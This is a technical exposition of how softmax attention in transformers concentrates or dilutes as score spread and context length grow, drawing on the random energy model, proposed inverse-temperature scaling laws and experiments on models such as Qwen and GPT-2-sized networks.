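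In the random energy model of a magnet, each of the $2^N$ configurations has an independent normal energy $E$ and, at temperature $T$, a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. These probabilities are a softmax of the scores $-E/T$, so an attention row with $n$ independent normal scores is the same model with tokens in place of configurations and $\log n$ in place of $N\log 2$. Cooling the magnet corresponds to multiplying all the attention scores by a larger constant. Derrida showed that below a critical temperature the magnet freezes into its lowest-energy configurations, which correspond to the tokens with the highest scores.

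The critical point follows from counting how many scores reach each height. Let the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Leaving out factors that matter little in a long row, the expected number of scores near height $s$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\log n - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This falls below one at $s = \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so a typical row has almost no scores above that height. Each score near $s$ adds $e^s$ to the softmax denominator, and together they add

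$$\exp\!\left(\log n - \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2} + s\right).$$

Higher scores have larger exponentials, but there are fewer of them. The best compromise is at $s = \sigma^2$, where the exponent is $\log n + \sigma^2/2$. This is the log-normal formula for the denominator, but it holds only if the row actually contains scores as high as $\sigma^2$. That requires $\sigma^2 < \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so condensation begins at

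$$\sigma_c = \sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Above $\sigma_c$, the few highest scores in a typical row account for most of its denominator. The log-normal formula still gives the correct average denominator over many rows, but rare rows with exceptionally high scores dominate that average.

The threshold is 3.7 for 1,024 tokens, 4.9 for 131,072 and 5.3 for a million. In a row of 1,024 tokens with $\sigma = 2$, most of the weight belongs to tokens with scores around 4, and the highest score should be at most about 7.4. With $\sigma = 4$, most of the weight would belong to tokens with scores around 16 according to the formula, but the highest score should be at most about 14.9.

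These thresholds hold for very long rows. The highest of 1,024 normal scores averages only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, not 3.7, so in practice attention condenses gradually, starting somewhat below the threshold.

### Entropy and participation ratio on each side

Below the threshold, the entropy is $\log n - \sigma^2/2$ to leading order, or equivalently $\log n\,(1 - \sigma^2/\sigma_c^2)$. As $\sigma$ increases, the ratio of the entropy to $\log n$ falls smoothly and reaches zero at $\sigma_c$.

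The participation ratio changes regime earlier. Its numerator is a sum of squared exponentials, $e^{2s}$, and the heights that contribute most to this sum are near $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. A typical row runs out of such scores at $\sigma = \sqrt{\log n/2}$, which is half the condensation threshold, or 1.9 for 1,024 tokens. The supplement to *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* derives the resulting three regimes:

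$$Y \approx \begin{cases} e^{\sigma^2}/n, & \sigma < \sigma_c/2,\\ e^{-(\sigma_c-\sigma)^2}, & \sigma_c/2 < \sigma < \sigma_c,\\ \text{of order one}, & \sigma > \sigma_c. \end{cases}$$

In the middle regime, a few top tokens make up most of the numerator, while many tokens still contribute to the denominator. The first formula can give impossible values there. For 1,024 tokens and $\sigma = 3$, it gives a participation ratio of 7.9, but the ratio is a sum of squared weights and cannot exceed 1.

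Derrida found a similar problem with averages of powers of the denominator, where the average of each power changes behaviour at a different temperature. The average of the squared denominator changes at $\sigma = \sqrt{\log n}$, or 2.6 for 1,024 tokens. Above this value, a few extreme rows make the standard deviation of the denominator larger than its mean, even though typical rows have not condensed.

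Above the threshold, the weights remain random even in an infinitely long row. Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, derives how many tokens to expect at each weight $w$. With $m = \sigma_c/\sigma$, the density is

$$P(w) = \frac{\sin(\pi m)}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{w(1-w)}\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{m}.$$

The average participation ratio is then $1 - m$. The average entropy, which is the average of $-\log w$ with each token counted by its weight $w$, is $\psi(1) - \psi(1-m)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function.

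At twice the threshold, $m = 1/2$. Integrating the density shows that one token holds more than half the weight in 64% of rows and more than 90% in 21%. A row has on average 1.9 tokens that each hold more than a tenth of the weight. The remaining weight is spread over many tokens with tiny shares, which raises the entropy but barely affects the participation ratio.

| Score spread as a multiple of $\sigma_c$ | Effective tokens, $e^H$ | Effective tokens, $1/Y$ |
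|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $n^{0.94}$ | $n^{0.88}$ |
| 0.5 | $n^{0.75}$ | $n^{0.5}$ |
| 0.75 | $n^{0.44}$ | $n^{0.13}$ |
| 1.5 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The table uses the average entropy and average participation ratio in the limit of long rows. Below the threshold, both effective numbers grow with context length, though at different rates. Above it, neither depends on context length.

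### Two failures of deep transformers at initialisation

The random energy model is the basis for Giorlandino and Goldt's predictions about which deep transformers can train. They write the standard deviation of the scores as $\beta\sqrt{\log n}$, so that the threshold for unrelated tokens is $\beta_c = \sqrt2$ at any context length. (This $\beta$ measures the size of the initial query and key matrices.)

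Tokens become more alike as they pass through the layers, which makes their scores correlated. If LayerNorm has fixed the vectors' lengths and the average cosine similarity between tokens is $\rho$, the threshold becomes

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, for instance, the threshold for the standard deviation of the scores rises from $1.41\sqrt{\log n}$ to $2\sqrt{\log n}$. The part that all keys have in common shifts every score in a row equally, so softmax cancels it. Only a fraction $1-\rho$ of the score variance distinguishes the tokens, and the standard deviation of that remaining part must still reach $\sqrt{2\log n}$ for a few tokens to take most of the attention.

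If the query, key and value matrices are random, one attention layer without skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) changes the average similarity from $\rho$ to

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)Y}.$$

Below the threshold, $Y$ tends to zero in a long context and $\rho'$ tends to 1. Every position outputs nearly the same average, which is called rank collapse. This can happen even when the weights are unequal, as long as no small group of tokens dominates. Above the threshold, tokens stay distinct. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4$, for example, $Y = 0.5$ and the similarity rises only to 0.67. But each position attends to a few tokens that happen to score highly under the random matrices, which is called entropy collapse.

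Skip connections can prevent rank collapse. If $\rho = 0.5$, $Y = 0$ and the value matrix preserves lengths on average, the similarity after the layer is 1 without a skip connection, 0.67 when the input is added at strength 1, and 0.56 at strength 2. Skip connections cannot prevent entropy collapse, because they do not change which tokens a position attends to. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore recommend starting below the threshold with sufficiently strong skip connections, which need to be stronger in deeper networks.

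They tested this on BERT-style text encoders, training them for one pass through a collection of short stories to fill in masked words.

| Layers | Initial scale $\beta$ | Skip strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | Trained |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1 | Failed, rank collapse |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | Failed, entropy collapse |

The models with large initial matrices had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause of their failure. In one-layer models initialized at a range of scales, the entropies of attention rows came to vary during training when $\beta$ was small, but fell quickly to near zero when $\beta$ was large.

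A widely used software library defaults to 0.02 for these model settings, which is about 70 times smaller than the threshold. Ordinary transformers therefore start far from condensation, and rank collapse is the more practical concern at initialisation. The entropy collapse that Zhai and colleagues observed must come from the scores growing during training.

Below the threshold, the gradients of the query and key matrices also vanish as the context grows. Giorlandino and Goldt confirmed that these gradients approach zero for contexts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens when $\beta$ is below about half the threshold. Training can still start, even though the theory appears to rule it out on either side of the threshold, because skip connections carry gradients to the token embeddings. The first update then breaks the symmetric arrangement of tokens that the calculation assumes.

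Half the threshold also matters for accuracy, since fluctuations in the softmax denominator of long rows follow a normal distribution only up to that point. Accordingly, the change between the two phases was smoother in simulations with 1,024 tokens than the sharp jump the theory predicts. The theory also assumes that every position can attend to the whole text. In a language model with a causal mask, it describes only late positions, because early ones attend to too few tokens.

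### A test with stored examples

A Hopfield network stores patterns and retrieves the one that best matches an input. In the exponential version, one retrieval step applies softmax attention over the stored patterns, then rounds each entry of the result to 1 or −1. In *Attention over noisy examples*, Alemanno (2026) stores $M$ noisy copies of each of several hidden originals and uses a new noisy copy of one original as the query. The goal is to recover that original, which the network has never stored.

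For copies of the correct original, the scores are approximately normal, with a common mean and a spread of

$$x = \beta\sqrt{N(1-r^2)},$$

where $N$ is the number of entries in a pattern and $r$ is the average agreement between a copy and its original, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect copy. The weights within this group therefore form a random energy model with $M$ tokens, which should condense at $x = \sqrt{2\log M}$.

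In simulations with different values of $N$, $M$ and $r$, the effective number of copies matched the predicted curve with no fitted parameter. Alemanno calls this number, the inverse of $Y$, the "participation ratio". At the threshold, three to six copies still shared the weight, and at twice the threshold about two did. The simulations are a good check on the formulas at realistic sizes, but their conditions favour the formulas because each score is a sum of many independent terms.

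Alemanno also ran a harder test on images, storing 256 black-and-white images per class and comparing them with new images of the same class. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the effective number again followed the curve closely. For the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, condensation required a larger spread than the theory predicts. At a spread of 4.4, well above the threshold of 3.3, about 28 images shared the weight, compared with a prediction of about 4.

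The Fashion-MNIST scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution overall (excess kurtosis 1.2), but the heavy tail was among the low scores, so it isn't evidence of earlier condensation. Only 0.6% of scores were more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution, and the gap between the top two scores was about a third of the expected size. When several images match the query almost equally well, softmax tends to give them similar weights.

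Whether condensation helped depended on the data. On the artificial patterns, the network recovered the original most accurately below the threshold, where it averaged many copies. On MNIST, classification was most accurate at 2.4 times the threshold, where only two or three images within the class shared the weight. Accuracy there was 90%, compared with 71% when each image was matched to one averaged prototype per class. Handwritten sevens come in several styles, so a few close matches are more informative than an average of all of them. An untrained head, in contrast, favours tokens that have no such relevance.

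Alemanno also trained a head to reconstruct corrupted examples, using gradient descent to learn both the stored patterns and the inverse temperature. Across 21 artificial datasets, the learned inverse temperature was between 0.55 and 2 times the condensation threshold, and exceeded the threshold in 12 cases. It was also 2.4 to 10 times the best value for recovering the originals. Lowering it by hand after training made the head recover the originals almost as well as a network that stored the examples directly. The training task favoured sharp attention because the easiest way to reconstruct an example is to attend to its stored copy.

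### Condensation when tokens change one another

All these calculations apply softmax once to fixed scores. In a deep network, each layer changes the token vectors, which changes the scores in the next layer. Gao, Yang and Chen study this feedback in a simplified network with no learned matrices (*Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*). At each step, every token vector moves part of the way towards the weighted average of the others and is then rescaled to its original length.

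The tokens start as $n$ random vectors of dimension $d = n$, with a score spread of about $\beta$. Two tokens that are slightly similar attend to each other more, which makes them even more similar. With this feedback, condensation begins at a value of $\beta$ that stays finite as $n$ grows. If the scores stayed fixed, condensation would require $\beta = \sqrt{2\log n}$, which grows without limit.

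Once small clusters exist, they are very stable. If the vectors have 1,024 dimensions and different clusters are unrelated, a token's score for a member of its own cluster is $32\beta$ higher than its score for a token outside it. With $\beta = 0.5$ and 1,024 tokens in total, each token in a cluster of two gives about 0.01% of its attention to the 1,022 tokens outside the cluster.

Gao and colleagues find three outcomes from a random start. At small $\beta$, all tokens align, as in rank collapse. Just above the onset of condensation, one huge cluster coexists with many tiny ones, and at larger $\beta$ only tiny clusters remain. Members of the huge cluster have nearly identical vectors but spread their attention over many tokens, so similar token vectors do not imply concentrated attention. Members of a tiny cluster attend to only a few tokens.

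The threshold is finite only if the dimension grows with the number of tokens. At a fixed dimension, scores are bounded and the participation ratio cannot exceed $e^{2\beta\sqrt d}/n$, so condensation must eventually disappear as the context grows. But for $d = 64$ and $\beta = 1$, this bound stays above 1 until about 9 million tokens. A bigger limitation is that the simulations run for as many steps as there are tokens, far more than a transformer has layers, so they show that feedback can lower the threshold but not by how much in a real model.

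### What carries over to trained heads

Trained heads violate the assumption of independence. A component common to all keys still cancels in the softmax, but near-duplicate keys lower the threshold for condensation. In the earlier example of 1,024 tokens in groups of four with identical scores, it falls from 3.7 to 3.3, and the weight condenses onto groups instead of single tokens. When there are groups within groups, condensation can happen in stages.

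Training also changes the scores. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) measured attention in Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The inverse temperature of their heads, a measure of how sharp attention is, grew roughly as the cube root of a measure of training time, so doubling the sharpness requires about an eightfold increase in that measure of time. The density of very small gaps between scores did not fall to zero, so some rows should contain near-ties that even quite sharp attention cannot separate.

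A head can also learn to concentrate its attention on a default token. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* trained small transformers to continue repeated pairs of tokens and examined positions in random text, where there was nothing to match. At such positions, an induction head can act as an attention sink by sending its weight to the first token. That token gets the weight because of what the head has learned, which no distribution of independent scores could predict.

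Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, drop the assumptions of normality and independence altogether. For a given row, let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens with scores within $t$ of the highest, including the top token itself. The critical inverse temperature is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

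For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, two tokens are within 1 of the top score and four are within 2, and both counts give $\Lambda = 0.69$. Hayase and Karakida prove that in long contexts the top two weights become indistinguishable if the inverse temperature is far below $\Lambda$, and that the entropy tends to zero if it is far above. Many near-ties make $\Lambda$ large, which fits the late condensation on Fashion-MNIST. For independent normal scores, the rule gives the random energy threshold up to a constant factor. The rule also determines how sharpness should scale with context length.

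The independent model is still useful for describing the background against which a relevant token competes. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) applies it in this way, treating the scores of irrelevant tokens as random energy levels. To get half the weight, the relevant token's exponentiated score must equal the sum of all the others. Measured from the background mean, its score must therefore be about

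$$\log n + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \quad (\sigma < \sigma_c) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{2\log n} \quad (\sigma > \sigma_c).$$

With 1,024 background tokens, this rises from 8.9 when $\sigma = 2$, as in the earlier sink example, to about 18.6 when $\sigma = 5$. A wider random spread makes a relevant token harder to find unless its own score also rises.

The model can also show whether concentration is likely to be due to chance. The rough fits to GPT-2 Small's average attention gave spreads of 2.0 to 2.7, below the threshold of 3.7 for its 1,024-token context. At a spread of 2.7, one token would hold half the weight by chance in about one row in 20, and far less often at 2.0. If a head regularly gives half its weight to one token at such spreads, the cause is probably a learned preference or a positional effect.

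## How sharp attention must become as the context grows

The condensation threshold for random scores rises with the length of the context, so a head with fixed parameters can attend sharply in a short text but diffusely in a long one. To prevent this, researchers multiply the scores by an inverse temperature β that grows with the number of tokens $n$. The proposed growth rates range from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$, depending mainly on the assumptions made about the scores just below the highest one.

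### Dilution

Suppose one token's score is exactly 1 higher than every other token's, however long the context is. Its attention weight is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + n - 1},$$

which equals one half when $\beta = \log(n-1)$. That is 6.9 for 1,024 tokens and 13.8 for a million. If β stays at 6.9 while the context grows to a million tokens, the weight falls to 0.1%. The token is still the best match by the same margin, but the small weights of the others now add up to nearly everything. This effect is called dilution. If the lead is Δ instead of 1, the β needed for half the weight is about $\log n/\Delta$.

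Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave an early proof that dilution is unavoidable in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest of the n scores in a row. No exponentiated score is more than $e^\delta$ times another, so no attention weight can exceed $e^\delta/n$. A transformer has a finite vocabulary, its feed-forward networks are continuous, and attention only averages, so the vectors entering a head stay within a bounded region however long the text is. This bounds δ, so every weight must shrink towards zero as n grows.

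They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the largest item in sets of those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

The theorem does not specify how long the context must be before dilution sets in. On a file of computer code with about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 over the heads of Google's Gemma 2B and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. With a δ of 5.7, no token can hold more than about 7% of the weight in a 4,000-token row. With a δ of 14.8, one token could hold half the weight against 2.6 million others. The largest δ in Gemma 7B was 32.7, at which one token could hold half the weight against more than 100 trillion others. Dilution is therefore a practical problem for typical heads, but not for those with the largest δ at any context length now in use. The theorem does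 not apply to heads with a positional penalty that grows without limit, because their scores have no lower bound.

Veličković and colleagues proposed an adaptive temperature that sharpens attention at inference time but keeps some weight on the next-highest-scoring tokens. Making β infinite would give the top token all the weight. They advise against doing this to a trained model because the wrong token is more likely to have the highest score on larger inputs.

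Near-ties make dilution worse. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that if a fixed fraction of all tokens score within a fixed distance of the best one, the best token's weight tends to zero as the context length $n$ grows. In the worst case, its lead over the other tokens must grow like $\log n$ to keep its weight from vanishing. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering does not necessarily help. A generated token can carry no more of a fact's signal than the attention weight placed on that fact when generating the token, so at least one reasoning token must still place enough weight on the fact in the diluted context.

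### Three laws and their assumptions

The slowest law, $\sqrt{\log n}$, assumes that scores are normally distributed, so the highest score moves further above the mean as the context grows, which offsets part of the dilution. The random energy model gives the same law, since its threshold for scores of unit variance is $\beta = \sqrt{2\log n}$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, explain the law through the gaps between the top scores. For normal scores, the average gap between the highest and the second highest is about $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, or 0.27 for 1,024 tokens and 0.19 for a million. For the top few tokens to keep sharing the weight, β has to grow as fast as these gaps shrink.

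Scaling the scores by $\log n$ suits a best token whose lead stays fixed as the context grows, as in the dilution example. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies every score by $s\log n$, where each head learns its own $s$. The attention weights are then proportional to $n$ raised to the power of $s$ times the score. Alibaba's first Qwen models apply a milder version, multiplying the scores by $\log n/\log n_{\text{train}}$ beyond the training length $n_{\text{train}}$. For a training length of 8,192, this factor is only 1.15 at 32,768 tokens.

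Chen and colleagues prove that $\log n$ is the critical scale for equally correlated tokens. In their simplified layer, queries, keys and values are all just the token vectors rescaled to length 1, and every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ. Each token then has a score of β for itself and βρ for every other token. With $\beta = c\log n$, the token's own exponentiated score is $n^{c}$, and the others add up to about $n \cdot n^{c\rho} = n^{1+c\rho}$. The two are equal when

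$$c = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

When $c$ is below its critical value, every token attends almost equally to all tokens, and a single layer without a skip connection makes them identical. When $c$ is above the critical value, every token attends only to itself and the layer changes nothing. At the critical value, the layer raises the similarity between tokens from $\rho$ to $4\rho/(1+3\rho)$, for example from 0.5 to 0.8.

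The change that the proof describes as abrupt is gradual at realistic lengths. For $\rho = 0.5$ and 1,024 tokens, a token puts half its attention on itself at the critical $c = 2$, a third at $c = 1.8$ and two thirds at $c = 2.2$. Chen and colleagues also treat tokens whose similarities vary between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. Tokens contract when $c$ is below $1/(1-\rho_1)$ and stay where they are when it is above $1/(1-\rho_2)$. In between, and under further assumptions, each token attends mainly to a small group of similar tokens, which is closer to what a useful head does. A token that attends only to itself is an odd model of retrieval, so the proof is mainly useful for showing that a fixed gap in similarity requires a scaling factor that grows as $\log n$.

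A fixed gap is harder to maintain when the vectors have a fixed number of dimensions $d$. As the context grows, some randomly placed tokens land closer to the query, and the critical β grows as a power of $n$, about $n^{2/(d-1)}$ according to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026).

The fastest law, $(\log n)^2$, comes from YaRN, a 2023 method for running trained models on longer texts. YaRN multiplies both queries and keys by $1 + 0.1\log(n/n_{\text{train}})$, so the scores grow by the square of this factor. The exponent is 2 because both are scaled, not because of any underlying model of the scores. For a model trained on 8,192 tokens, YaRN multiplies the scores by 1.30 at 32,768 tokens, while Qwen multiplies them by 1.15.

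| Growth of β | Assumption about the scores | Increase in β from 1,024 to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ | Independent and normal | 1.4 times |
| $\log n$ | The best token leads by a fixed gap | 2.0 times |
| $(\log n)^2$ | None stated | 4.0 times |

### Counting close competitors

Hayase and Karakida showed that all three laws can be correct, each for a different kind of attention row. Their critical scale Λ from the previous section is the largest value of $\log N(t)/t$, where $N(t)$ counts the tokens within $t$ of the highest score, including the top token itself. It follows that $N(t)$ never exceeds $e^{\Lambda t}$, and it equals $e^{\Lambda t}$ at one particular gap, $t = \Delta$. The proof that attention changes regime around Λ has two halves, and both work with the softmax denominator after subtracting the highest score from every score. If token $j$ is $g_j$ below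 the top, this denominator is

$$Z = \sum_j e^{-\beta g_j} = \beta\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}N(t)\,dt,$$

and the top token's weight is $1/Z$. The integral is correct because a token enters the count at $t = g_j$, and from there on it contributes exactly $e^{-\beta g_j}$.

For β above Λ, replace $N(t)$ with its upper limit $e^{\Lambda t}$. The integral becomes $\beta/(\beta-\Lambda)$, so the top token's weight is at least

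$$1 - \frac{\Lambda}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 10\Lambda$, one token has at least 90% of the weight, and the entropy is at most 0.34 nats. This upper bound on the entropy tends to zero as $\beta/\Lambda$ grows.

For β below Λ, look only at the tokens within Δ of the top. There are $N(\Delta) = e^{\Lambda\Delta}$ of them, and each adds at least $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ to the denominator, so

$$Z \ge N(\Delta)^{1-\beta/\Lambda}.$$

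The runner-up is also within Δ of the top. Hayase and Karakida combine these facts to show that the top two weights differ by at most $0.74\,\beta/\Lambda$ when β is below half of Λ. When β is a tenth of Λ, the difference is less than 0.08.

The second half of the theorem does not by itself establish dilution, because the top two weights are also nearly equal when two near-duplicates share all the attention. For every weight to vanish, the number of close competitors $N(\Delta)$ must also grow without limit. If two tokens tie exactly for first place, Λ is infinite and no β can separate them.

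The earlier laws follow from different shapes of $N(t)$. If every other token is the same distance Δ below the top, $N(t)$ jumps from 1 to $n$ at $t = \Delta$, and

$$\Lambda = \frac{\log n}{\Delta}.$$

This is the dilution formula. For equally correlated tokens, the gap is $1-\rho$, so the formula gives the critical scale $\log n/(1-\rho)$ that Chen and colleagues found. For normal scores, the number of competitors within $t$ of the top score grows roughly like $e^{t\sqrt{2\log n}}$, so Λ is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. For Λ to grow like $(\log n)^2$, the gap between the top score and a large group of competitors must shrink like $1/\log n$ as the context grows.

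A few near-duplicates of the top token can determine how sharp attention must be. Suppose three tokens score 0.1 below the top and all the others score 1 below. Then $\Lambda$ is the larger of $\log 4/0.1 = 13.9$ and $\log n$. For 1,024 tokens, the near-duplicates determine $\Lambda$, and lengthening the context has no effect on it until the context reaches about a million tokens. A head may not need to be this sharp, because averaging the four top tokens does no harm if their value vectors are similar. The theory uses only scores, so it still counts these tokens as competitors to be separated.

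### Measured exponents

Hayase and Karakida tested the theory by checking whether Λ, measured from a model's scores, grows at the rate that works best for β. They wrote both as powers of $\log n$ and compared the exponents.

The first test ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, with the scores multiplied by $(\log n/\log 8{,}192)^\xi$ for a range of exponents ξ, and measured perplexity on the second half of each stretch of text. The second test trained GPT-124M, a model the same size as GPT-2 Small, from scratch with a separate learnable inverse temperature for each of its 1,024 context lengths, then fitted a power of $\log n$ to the learned values.

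| Model and text | Length or stage of training | Best or learned exponent | Exponent from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, books | 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, books | 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, mathematical papers | 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, mathematical papers | 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT-124M, SlimPajama | 25,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.54 |
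| GPT-124M, SlimPajama | 100,000 steps | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-124M, OpenWebText | 25,000 steps | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-124M, OpenWebText | 100,000 steps | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In both columns, Qwen needs faster growth than $\log n$ and GPT-124M needs slower growth, so no single law suits both. Qwen's own multiplier was not the best choice for Qwen at these lengths. The GPT-124M result also casts some doubt on Scalable-Softmax, because Nakanishi chose $\log n$ from the same kind of experiment. Nakanishi's fit included a free constant, which can absorb much of the curvature. When Hayase and Karakida allowed that constant, an exponent of 1 fitted best in only 3 of 28 snapshots.

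The exponents are much less certain than they appear in the table. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, $\log n$ grows by only 15%, so an exponent of 1 multiplies the scores by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 multiplies them by 1.33, which many other formulas could also produce. The perplexity search also moved in steps of 0.5 and used only four books and five papers. For GPT-124M on OpenWebText, the learned exponent rises from 0.38 to 0.62 if the fit leaves out the first 200 context lengths instead of the first ten. The gap of 0.27 in the last row is several times the stated uncertainties.

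Across individual rows of Qwen's scores, the median weight of the top token rose from about 0.1% at β = Λ/10 to 15–20% at Λ/2, 40–45% at Λ and about 96% at 4Λ. Λ is therefore a good marker of where a row changes from diffuse to concentrated, though the theorem guarantees part of this pattern for any scores.

The marker also shows that heads need not operate at the critical scale. The row that Hayase and Karakida chose as representative of Qwen at 32,768 tokens has a Λ of 4.2, but the best multiplier was about 1.33, so the row is about three times too flat to concentrate on one token. The test therefore supports the claim that β should grow at the same rate as Λ, but it doesn't show that β should equal Λ.

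The theory takes a model's scores as given and does not derive $N(t)$ from its architecture, positional encoding, training data or training process. To find which law a new model needs, someone must first run it on long texts and measure its scores. The analysis also had to exclude rows with exact ties, which made up 7–9% of Qwen's rows and 3–6% of GPT-124M's.

### Scaling that depends on distance

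As the context grows, distant tokens collectively take weight away from the most recent ones. Increasing β, which multiplies every score in a row by the same number, does not reliably restore that weight. Anson and colleagues therefore make the scaling depend on the distance $t$ between the two tokens. They want a head to give similar total weight to tokens 10–100 positions back, 100–1,000 back, 1,000–10,000 back and so on, and to be more selective in the more distant ranges.

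Assume that the original scores are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The rule multiplies each score by $a_t$ and adds $m_t$, so the new score at distance $t$ has mean $m_t$ and variance $a_t^2$. Equal weight for each range requires the average exponentiated score to fall like $1/t$. Since that average is $e^{m_t + a_t^2/2}$, they set

$$m_t + \frac{a_t^2}{2} = \frac12 - \log\!\left(1+\frac{t}{\tau}\right),$$

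where τ is a distance within which scores barely change. To control how selective attention is, they also keep the weighted average score the same at every distance, which means $m_t + a_t^2 = 1$. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

$$a_t^2 = 1 + 2\log\!\left(1+\frac{t}{\tau}\right), \qquad m_t = -2\log\!\left(1+\frac{t}{\tau}\right).$$

With their preferred $\tau = 10$, the score of a token 1,000 positions back is multiplied by 3.2 and then lowered by 9.2. The expected contributions to the softmax denominator are about 28 from tokens 10–100 positions back, 37 from those 100–1,000 back and 38 from those 1,000–10,000 back. Without the rule, each range would contribute ten times as much as the one before.

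The multiplier grows like $\sqrt{2\log t}$, the same rate as the condensation threshold, but stays slightly below it. Attention in distant ranges therefore gets much sharper without collapsing onto a few tokens. In simulations, the entropy within a range grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the number of tokens attended to rises with distance, but more slowly than the number available.

Anson and colleagues trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. "Partial rotary" encoding omits the slowest of the position-dependent rotations used in standard rotary encoding. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For the retrieval test, they briefly fine-tuned each model to find three "magic numbers" hidden in a text.

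| Method | Loss at 4,000 tokens | Loss at 16,000 | Loss at 64,000 | Retrieval at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 3.261 | 3.936 | 5.260 | 0% |
| Rotary, scores times $s\log n$ | 3.260 | 3.273 | 3.378 | 6% |
| Partial rotary | 3.260 | 3.984 | 5.735 | 0% |
| Partial rotary, scores times $s\log n$ | 3.256 | 3.262 | 3.317 | 94% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.272 | 3.270 | 0.3% |
| Partial rotary, scale-invariant rule | 3.244 | 3.235 | 3.247 | 97% |

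Scaling by $\log n$ prevents most of the increase in loss at 64,000 tokens, but with ordinary rotary encoding the model still cannot retrieve the numbers. Sharper attention is therefore not enough if the positional encoding fails at long distances. With ALiBi, the loss hardly changes with length because predicting ordinary text depends mostly on nearby words, but its penalty reduces attention to distant tokens almost to zero.

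The scale-invariant rule did best overall and also had the lowest loss in a comparison of models with 304 million parameters. These results don't show that $\sqrt{\log n}$ is a better law than $\log n$, because the rule both changes the multiplier and adds a distance penalty. The rule also worked poorly with ordinary rotary encoding.

Later evidence for length-dependent scaling is stronger on retrieval. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compares one model with and without logarithmic scaling of its queries. At 64,000 tokens, scaling raised accuracy at finding a single hidden fact from 1% to 100%, and from 0% to 83% when the text contained several similar facts. On a harder task, following chains of variable assignments, scaling made little difference at 16,000 tokens (19% with it, 17% without), but at 64,000 the scaled model got 21% and the unscaled model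 0%.

### A bound on retrieval

A relevant token can lose attention through dilution, but also when a single irrelevant token outscores it by chance, which becomes more likely as the context grows. Ghaffari and colleagues use this second effect to derive an upper limit on accuracy. Their model has one decisive token with a score of at most $S$, and $n$ distractors with independent normal scores of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the decisive token's attention weight is below a threshold $h$, the model answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$, its accuracy without the evidence.

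The proof needs only the highest distractor. If its score exceeds the decisive token's by $\log\frac{1-h}{h}$ or more, the decisive token's weight cannot be above $h$, even if all the other distractors are ignored. The probability that no distractor reaches this level is a product of $n$ equal factors, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{S + \log\frac{1-h}{h}}{\sigma}\right)^{n}.$$

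If σ = 1, the score cap is 4, the threshold is half the weight and accuracy is zero without the evidence, the bound for $n$ distractors is $\Phi(4)^n$. This is 97% for 1,000 distractors, 73% for 10,000 and 4% for 100,000. To keep the bound at 90%, the cap must be 3.7 for 1,000 distractors and 4.7 for 100,000. In general, the cap must grow like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

This condition is necessary but, in the example, far from sufficient. With σ = 1, each distractor adds $e^{1/2} = 1.65$ to the softmax denominator on average, while the decisive token adds $e^4 = 55$, so about 33 distractors take half the weight. With 1,000 distractors, the decisive token has about 3% of the weight, and under the model's assumptions the accuracy is practically zero where the bound allows 97%. To keep half the weight, the token needs a score of about 7.4 against 1,000 distractors and 12.0 against 100,000. Ghaffari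 and colleagues mention this second kind of failure but leave it out of the bound. As with any relevant token among random competitors, the required score grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$ only above the condensation threshold and like $\log n$ below it.

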